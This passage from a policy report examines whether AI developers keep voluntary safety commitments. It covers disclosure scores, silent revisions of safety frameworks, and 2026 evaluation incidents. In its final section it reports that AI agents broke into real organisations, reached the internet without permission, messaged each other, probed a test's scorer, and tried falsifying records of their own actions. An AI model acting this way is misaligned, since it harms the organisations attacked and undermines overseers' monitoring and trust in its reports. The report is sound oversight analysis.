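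Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record had the most to improve but were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats qualifies the theory that the threat of regulation produces useful voluntary action. A threat may well produce more promises, but companies may be less likely to keep promises made under threat. Short and Toffel explain this by managers' motives, since people who choose to regulate themselves may feel more obliged to do it properly. A simpler explanation is that facilities that volunteered without a threat were already better run. Regulators also choose where to inspect, so closely watched facilities may differ from the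 rest in other ways.

Surveillance differs from threats because an inspector who visits regularly can find out whether a company has kept its promise, while an official who demands a promise may never check. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties. If their result carries over to AI, legislators should give less weight to a safety pledge that a developer signed under pressure, unless someone is checking whether the developer keeps it.

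Customers can help check whether companies follow voluntary standards. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held certificates under international management standards. The companies chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore comply to quite different degrees.

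King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care, the chemical association's programme, had no regulator in this role, and competition law limited the penalties the association could impose on its members.

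King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Competitors are badly placed to judge a company fairly, and outsiders can't judge it without good information. A state regulator or an independent certifier could play this role, as might journalists and campaign groups that publish companies' results. The Tuck School of Business article similarly lists pressure from government or campaign groups, clear and impartial evaluation, and often third-party checks.

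The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Short and Toffel's data from many facilities support the need for close inspection, but the evidence for outside penalties comes partly from comparing two programmes that differed in several other ways. The nuclear institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and government regulation had reduced competition among the institute's members.

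Researchers could expose these problems only because they had data from outside the companies' voluntary reports. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a separate law made plants report their emissions, and Kim and Lyon could test the registry because they had figures for total emissions. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Why AI is harder to measure

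Frontier AI has only a few companies to study, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had 18,850 yearly observations of plants. They also point out that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. AI has this problem too, since many developers promised safety frameworks together at the Seoul summit.

The nuclear institute may have succeeded partly because a small industry is easier to supervise. But nuclear operators had little reason to race each other. AI developers compete intensely, so they have more to gain from cutting a test short and would probably be more reluctant to report a rival's failings to a regulator if that meant exposing their own.

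AI products also change much faster. A chemical plant may make similar products for years, so researchers could track the same chemicals at the same plants for a decade. An AI developer may replace both a model and its tests within months. If the new model gets a lower score for dangerous capabilities on a harder test, outsiders can't tell whether it is safer. By the time outsiders finish checking a system card, customers may have moved to the next model.

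The largest difference is that AI has no agreed measure of harm comparable to tonnes emitted. Even toxic chemicals are hard to compare. King and Lenox's toxicity weights had a correlation of 0.43 with a set that the Environmental Protection Agency was developing, and only 0.13 with another from Purdue University. Using the Purdue weights didn't change their findings, but they at least knew how many pounds of each chemical to apply the weights to. A score on a biology test measures what a model can do, while the harm that follows depends on who uses the model and which safeguards work.

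King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to reveal much about how well a company is run, and catastrophic misuse of an AI model would be even rarer. Kim and Lyon could compare companies' reported reductions with their emissions, but an outsider checking a system card has no similar independent record of total harm, even after rerunning the developer's tests.

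## Studies of what AI developers have disclosed

Researchers who study AI have no independent record of harm to compare with developers' claims, so they have mostly scored developers' documents against lists of questions. The scores measure how much a company has put in writing, not how well it tests its models or whether it keeps its promises.

### Evidence on the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting to the public. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks them against what each company had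 published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed the commitments about a year after the others. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every risk the commitments listed.

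Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. These are nearly the same finding, because six of the first seven signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Signing early therefore probably had little effect on scores, and the high scores more likely reflect the resources and prominence of the largest developers.

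These scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so anyway, and Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. They recommend that companies report on their progress soon after making a commitment, partly to clear this up.

In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, broad participation did more than ambition to forestall regulation. The spread of scores therefore matters, because a list of sixteen signatories looks like broad participation whether they can document 83% of their promises or 13%.

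### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no document from that company showing that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full without publishing evidence of it and score zero on all of them.

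A company that discloses little may still have good practices, and this is clearest for the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a zero in their text and full marks in their chart. Both averages are very low, but companies have a good reason to say little about how they guard their weights. The details could help a thief, so a zero is weak evidence of poor security. It does suggest some unnecessary secrecy, because for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

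A score of zero is much more informative for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. A reward attracts only people who have heard of it, so a company that offers one has every reason to advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%.

A point is also weak evidence that a company met a commitment. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies don't make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks by default. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers were stricter with companies' claims about themselves. Salesforce said its existing reward scheme for security flaws met the commitment on outside reporting, but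 the researchers gave it no credit because it never stated that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed their method before each of the later editions, so the averages are not directly comparable.

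The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies in 2023 using public information that its researchers found. The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, and fourteen did. Those companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, so the researchers' requests caused much of the 21-point rise in the average score.

For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from the old ones and left nine unchanged. Some became harder to satisfy. A developer could once earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

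The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which were not in the 2024 edition, averaged about 22 and pulled the overall average down. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025. The published figures allow a direct comparison for eight of them, whose average fell from 53 to 47, or about 6 points, compared with 17 points for the overall average. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, also had a slightly lower score.

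Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because the questions changed and some became stricter. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other seven fell. Mistral fell furthest, by 37, but it had written its own report in 2024 and didn't in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as those that leave it to the researchers, partly because they can add information that outsiders couldn't find.

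The averages greatly exaggerate the decline, but some companies did disclose less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it caught and punished misuse, but it wrote much less about this in its card for o3, a later model. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but gave no similar description for Llama 4.

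### Why five large developers score in the middle

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, well below IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) but well above Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The five members' earlier scores in the table are calculated from the yearly changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
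| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The average for these five was the same in 2025 as in 2023, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 42 points to 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

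Companies with similar totals can also disclose different things. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. If the companies had followed a common disclosure policy, their results would probably have matched more often.

Customers and competitors explain much of the pattern without reference to regulation. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, and IBM advertises its openness to these customers. OpenAI and Google also sell to millions of consumers, who have little use for a list of data sources. The largest developers disclose least about their training data and computing power. Google argues that publishing how much computing it used would help competitors work out its methods, and developers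 facing copyright lawsuits have a reason not to describe their data.

A company that wanted to forestall a law would also disclose just enough to avoid standing out. The index is a poor measure of whether a company has done this, because most of its indicators concern matters such as data, energy use and customer numbers, whereas the American state laws are about catastrophic risk. IBM earned its point for reporting risk tests by publishing scores for how its model handled subjects such as violence, discrimination and explicit content. Those results are useful to a business customer but don't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer could therefore score far below IBM and still tell the public more about dangerous capabilities.

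### Whether the fall tracks a weaker regulatory threat

If developers disclose to forestall regulation, they should disclose less when regulation becomes less likely. At first sight, the index scores seem consistent with this. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, California's governor vetoed a strict AI bill and a new US administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI. All five large American developers in the table scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

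The threat of regulation had not clearly receded everywhere, though. While the researchers were scoring companies in the summer of 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice was about to take effect. Mistral, a French company that would have had more reason to follow EU policy than American policy, had the largest fall. IBM and Writer, both American, had the largest rises. Legislators were arguably never much concerned with those two, so their rises may be weak evidence against the theory. But the remaining evidence for it is five companies whose scores fell in a year when the questions became harder.

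The yearly averages of 37, 58 and 41 show only one rise and one fall, so anything else that rose and then fell would match them. For example, the number of companies submitting their own reports went from zero to fourteen to seven, which fits the averages at least as well as any explanation based on American politics. A proper test would use the same questions every year, cover only evaluation findings, and compare companies that faced a new law with companies that didn't.

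Later editions may be even harder to use for this purpose. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores on the subject developers have been most secretive about. Such a rise would reflect compliance with a law rather than voluntary disclosure.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

The index records whether a company has published something on a subject. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the companies' safety frameworks commit them to. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. They also named six companies that had promised at the Seoul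 summit to publish frameworks but had not done so.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, and an industry a few years old was unlikely to match aviation on it. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion, which is three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading the field. Some of those companies may find it easy to make bold promises because they don't expect to build a model that would trigger them.

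Much of the weakness is in the wording. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and they found tentative wording in most companies' provisions on important actions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk, because the frameworks use words like "severe" without saying what counts as severe. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed.

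These scores apply only to the text of the frameworks, so a company can score well while ignoring its framework, or badly despite testing carefully. Stelling and colleagues belong to SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework they placed third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

Rankings also depend heavily on what they measure. Google DeepMind and Meta scored almost the same here, at 20% and 21%, but AI Lab Watch, another group that scores AI companies, gave them 20% and 5%. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and 53% on the White House commitments. A company that wants to impress a legislator can usually find a ranking in which it does well.

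### Framework changes that companies don't mention

A safety framework is less reliable if the company is willing to change it. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI models that substantially accelerate AI research, such as by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The next version compared the acceleration with "historical rates" and dropped the example of a doubling. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but gave no indication that it had removed the example.

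In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve companies' frameworks, and any explanations the companies had published for their changes. He then followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. He counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose or what follows from a result.

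Companies had published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Under Zhu's strict standard, a reader of the explanation alone could not have identified 64% of these changes. This standard counts a change as unidentified if the company mentioned only the general subject, for instance by writing that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Under a lenient standard that accepts such hints, the figure is 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

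| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
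| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and including these lowers the share to about 48%. Neither percentage is a good measure of whether frameworks are getting better or worse overall, because a trivial addition counts as much as the loss of a promise to halt development.

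More tellingly, companies were less open about bad news. By the strict standard, their explanations failed to identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which makes it more persuasive than the pooled figures alone. Economists predict this kind of selective disclosure for test results, although Zhu does not infer that anyone intended it. The employees who write the explanations may mention what they added more often because they are proudest of it.

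### How far to trust the coding

Only Zhu and a set of AI models decided what counted as a material change or an adequate explanation. A Claude model coded the rows first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually. He had the same model repeat the coding three times, re-examined every row where any repeat differed from his coding, and gave a sample of 50 commitments to two other Claude models.

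The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, and this agreement was below the level researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions. The disagreement had only a modest effect on the results. In the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two other models' coding, compared with 58% under Zhu's.

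Agreement among models from one family may reflect shared mistakes, and no independent human checked the results. Anthropic also makes the Claude models and wrote the frameworks that account for 165 of the 392 changes. But leaving out both of Anthropic's revisions changes the strict rate from 64% to 66%, so the main result doesn't depend on how Claude treated its own developer. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but the broad conclusion that companies leave many changes unexplained seems fairly safe, since Zhu quotes the text each decision is based on.

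Anyone with both versions of a document can compare them to find changes that the company didn't mention, and a nonprofit called The Midas Project already logs unannounced edits. Comparing versions takes time that a legislator's staff may not have, and it is impossible if the old version is gone. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its web address or version label, and two of these involved material changes.

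The new laws only partly address this. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, and the EU Code requires developers to explain how and why a framework changed. Neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for five completed afterwards. That is far too few revisions to judge the law by, but there is no sign that it helped.

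### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0, removing its commitments to pause on its own, whatever competitors did. It explained at length why it removed them, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this favourably with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, which had softened commitments without a clear justification. However, Anthropic left much of the weakening in version 3.0 unexplained.

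Anthropic was less open about the details. It had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's explanation did not mention 27 of the 86, even indirectly. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also did not say that the commitments on security audits missing from the new version were now in a separate compliance document.

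That compliance document may help explain the rewrite. Anthropic published it in December 2025, shortly before California began to enforce large developers' frameworks, and part of its wording follows the state law almost exactly. Regulators can now fine a large developer for breaking promises in its published framework, so it has good reason to separate what it must do from what it hopes to do. It could also have other reasons for dropping a promise to pause unilaterally, especially the fear of falling behind competitors that had made no such promise.

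The timing fits the prediction that companies which disclose to forestall a law will do less once it has passed. Zhu's wider figures don't, because companies were already loosening their frameworks while those frameworks were still voluntary. Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, weakenings made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments before January 2026 and 72% afterwards.

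### Results with and without safeguards

The most valuable disclosures are test results, and it matters a great deal which version of the model the developer tested. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 dangerous biology questions without safeguards, and 3 with the filters and trained refusals that customers will encounter. A developer that publishes only the 3 is telling the truth but concealing what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way round the filters. If it publishes only the 60, readers can't tell whether the product is safe to sell. They need both numbers, and an account of how hard the testers tried to defeat the safeguards.

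Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well those safeguards worked. Amazon and Microsoft commit in their frameworks to testing models again once safeguards are in place. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, no company scored more than 25% for showing that its protections against misuse were good enough for the risks it had identified.

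Developers are much more willing to publish results that help sales than results about risk. Twelve of the thirteen developers reported tests of what their models could do, but only four reported tests of risk by the time of release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results attract customers, while risk results could be used against the company in a lawsuit. The difference supports the commercial and legal explanations for disclosure. Those explanations account less well for Anthropic and OpenAI publishing results on dangerous capabilities, which most of their competitors have avoided.

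The index gives a company a point for reproducible results only if it releases its code and prompts, because outsiders need to know exactly how the developer ran a test to repeat it. Only IBM earned the point for risk tests, and no company earned it for tests of safeguards. The standard is sensible for tests of bias but dangerous for tests involving pathogens, because the prompts might help an attacker. For those tests, it would be safer for the developer to publish an outline of the method, with the number of questions, the experts' scores and the effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities, and to let a trusted evaluator repeat the full test.

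### Late and missing reports

Risk results are most useful before people start relying on the model, and the index counts them only if the developer publishes them at release. A company that publishes them weeks later therefore gets the same zero as one that never does. The two should be treated differently, because although a late report comes after customers have adopted the model and after the developer has lost its best opportunity to respond to criticism, it still lets competitors and legislators learn from the findings.

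xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Its framework was still changing at the time. The draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. In August xAI published a final version without those thresholds. In the same revision it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

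The sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had passed them, and thresholds in a draft are not yet promises. But outsiders had little chance to find out whether that was the reason. In the economic models of disclosure, silence is easiest to excuse when nobody knows whether a company has run a test. xAI had given up that excuse by promising to share results. Its silence could mean that it had test results it didn't want to publish or that it had not run the tests properly.

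### Whether outside evaluators may publish

Developers often cite outside testing as a reason to believe their results. Five of the thirteen companies in the index name the parties they hire to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Naming the evaluator helps, but readers also need to know whether it could have published a result the developer disliked.

Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve companies scored zero. As with the White House commitments, a zero means the promise is missing from the document. A contract between a developer and an evaluator might still contain it, but readers of a system card don't usually see that contract.

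Evaluators' right to publish matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer hires five evaluators, and two find serious problems. If the developer decides which reports appear, it can publish only the three favourable ones, all of them accurate. Readers who don't know there were five evaluators have no reason to suspect that any reports are missing. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and often for payment, so they may soften a report without being asked.

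At least two developers, xAI and OpenAI, have weakened their promises about outside access. OpenAI's first framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that version 2 had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change.

Independent researchers may break a company's terms of use when they probe its model for flaws. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found company policies discourage this work because researchers fear legal action. A developer could reduce that fear by promising not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith. The promise would cost little money, but the developer would give up some control over what the public learns.

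## How developers disclosed the evaluation failures of 2026

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations. Embarrassing findings like these are a better test of voluntary disclosure than most of what developers publish, which does them little harm. A developer that admits to such a break-in tells customers that it couldn't contain its own product and provides evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

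OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what had happened. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists had found out about them.

### Who made each incident public

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations.

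Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information, broke the news of Meta's incident, citing unnamed sources. Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026), and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 August. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google confirmed the story the same week, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

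The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular, an outside testing company, and in each case the models had internet access by mistake. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names OpenAI as an Irregular client with such an incident, but OpenAI says the test that led to the Hugging Face attack was internal.

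| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public first | What the developer made public | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July, with related activity from May | Staff saw related activity in late May; OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | A statement with updates, a conference talk on 5 August and a technical report on 26 August | No clear duty to tell the public; a duty to tell regulators is arguable |
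| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | A detailed account of each incident | No clear duty to tell the public; possibly one to tell EU regulators |
| Meta | By late July | Probably by late July, from Irregular | The Information, in early August | A brief statement to the press on 5 August | No clear duty to tell the public |
| Google | May | Late July at the latest, from Irregular | The Wall Street Journal, in September | Confirmation and comments to reporters on 18 September | No clear duty to tell the public; Google says it notified authorities |

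Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a legal duty in its announcement. Of the four, OpenAI most arguably has a duty to report to California, because its agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Reportable incidents there include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. California keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know if OpenAI had filed one.

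### How much choice each developer had

OpenAI went public one day after it connected its models to the attack, and Anthropic six days after it identified all three of its incidents. Meta did so perhaps a week or two after Irregular's warning. Google went public at least seven weeks after the warning and about four months after the incidents, and only when a newspaper had the story.

OpenAI's speed is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again because its security staff had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we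 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. From then on, Hugging Face could have publicly named OpenAI, so staying silent would have delayed disclosure by a few days at most.

Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, and its account is the best example from 2026 of a developer publishing a damaging finding that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its old records, which a developer that feared a bad result could have left alone. Its account also includes details that a company would normally prefer to keep private. One model realised that it was inside a real company's systems, carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded malicious software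 that ran on 15 real computers.

The example is imperfect because Anthropic had told Irregular and was contacting the victims, any of whom might have talked, and OpenAI's announcement had made such incidents newsworthy. Anthropic also used the occasion to compare itself favourably with OpenAI, pointing out that it had found the incidents through its own review and that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. It warned, however, that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, so the July count was incomplete.

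Meta said much less. Huo Jingnan of NPR described its statement as "very brief and vague" (Huo (2026), *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison (2026)) quotes part of the statement, in which Meta's spokesperson attributes the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a similar fault as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. One of Mann's sources added that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems, a detail readers need to judge how serious the incident was.

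Google said it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time. Before it stopped, Gemini had already guessed a password and entered a real company's system. Google had told the three companies, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Private notice protects the victims by letting them change their passwords, but legislators and other developers learn nothing from it. Google's reasoning would also let a developer keep quiet about any break-in as long as it was satisfied with its model's behaviour.

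Each disclosure probably made the next one harder to avoid. Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its own review, and it urged other developers to do the same. It also named Irregular, which gave reporters a reason to ask Irregular's other clients whether they had had similar incidents. Even so, Google's incidents stayed out of the news until September.

### What OpenAI left for later

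OpenAI's July announcement described the attack but did not mention earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The technical report published the same day adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the same kind of test that later led to the Hugging Face attack. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

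The June alert is among the most damaging facts in the record, and OpenAI published it itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings. A company that wanted to disclose just enough to calm legislators would have had good reason to leave the alert out. But members of Congress had asked for the internal logs by then, so OpenAI may have expected the alert to come out anyway. OpenAI also included the alert only in the technical report, not in the shorter account that most people would read.

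Some of OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July it wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Readers learned a month later that a different internal model had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, and that it came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release. OpenAI says it trained this model differently from Astra and never intended to release it, but a customer worried about the next product would still have wanted to know about the 19 July incident.

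### Who controlled the outside reports

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate how its agents had behaved. They published 91 pages on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to steal the test's answers.

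Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms on which they worked:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs of trouble in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned one visit of two days, but invited them back after they raised questions about its data, and it eventually gave them a fuller set of records.
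- They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, when their private version for OpenAI had more than a hundred.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation as out of scope. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they couldn't vouch for it.

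The investigators did have one useful protection. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. If OpenAI had insisted on cutting an important finding, readers would have seen a warning. None of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined included a commitment to even this much. But the statement covers only what OpenAI cut from the text, not what the investigators would have found in May's records.

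The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been more critical if METR didn't need developers' cooperation for its next investigation.

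Critics wanted investigations to be much more independent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, and asked for investigators to have control over what they publish and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. METR has since asked for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents, and to let outside experts run the models involved and study their training data. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, so the break-ins described here are only the best-known cases.

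Anthropic planned a broader outside review. In July, it said it was discussing one with METR, which would get all the transcripts and some access to the models. About a month later, it was still planning the review.

### The reasons developers gave

OpenAI said in July that it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened and to show what models could now do. In August it called the attack a "warning shot" and said it wanted to share lessons with the industry. These reasons are plausible, since security teams elsewhere could act on the information. The July announcement also had some commercial value. OpenAI described the attack as showing "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited other defenders to apply for access to its models. Because the accident was also evidence of how capable its product was, disclosing it was somewhat less damaging to OpenAI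 than it first appears.

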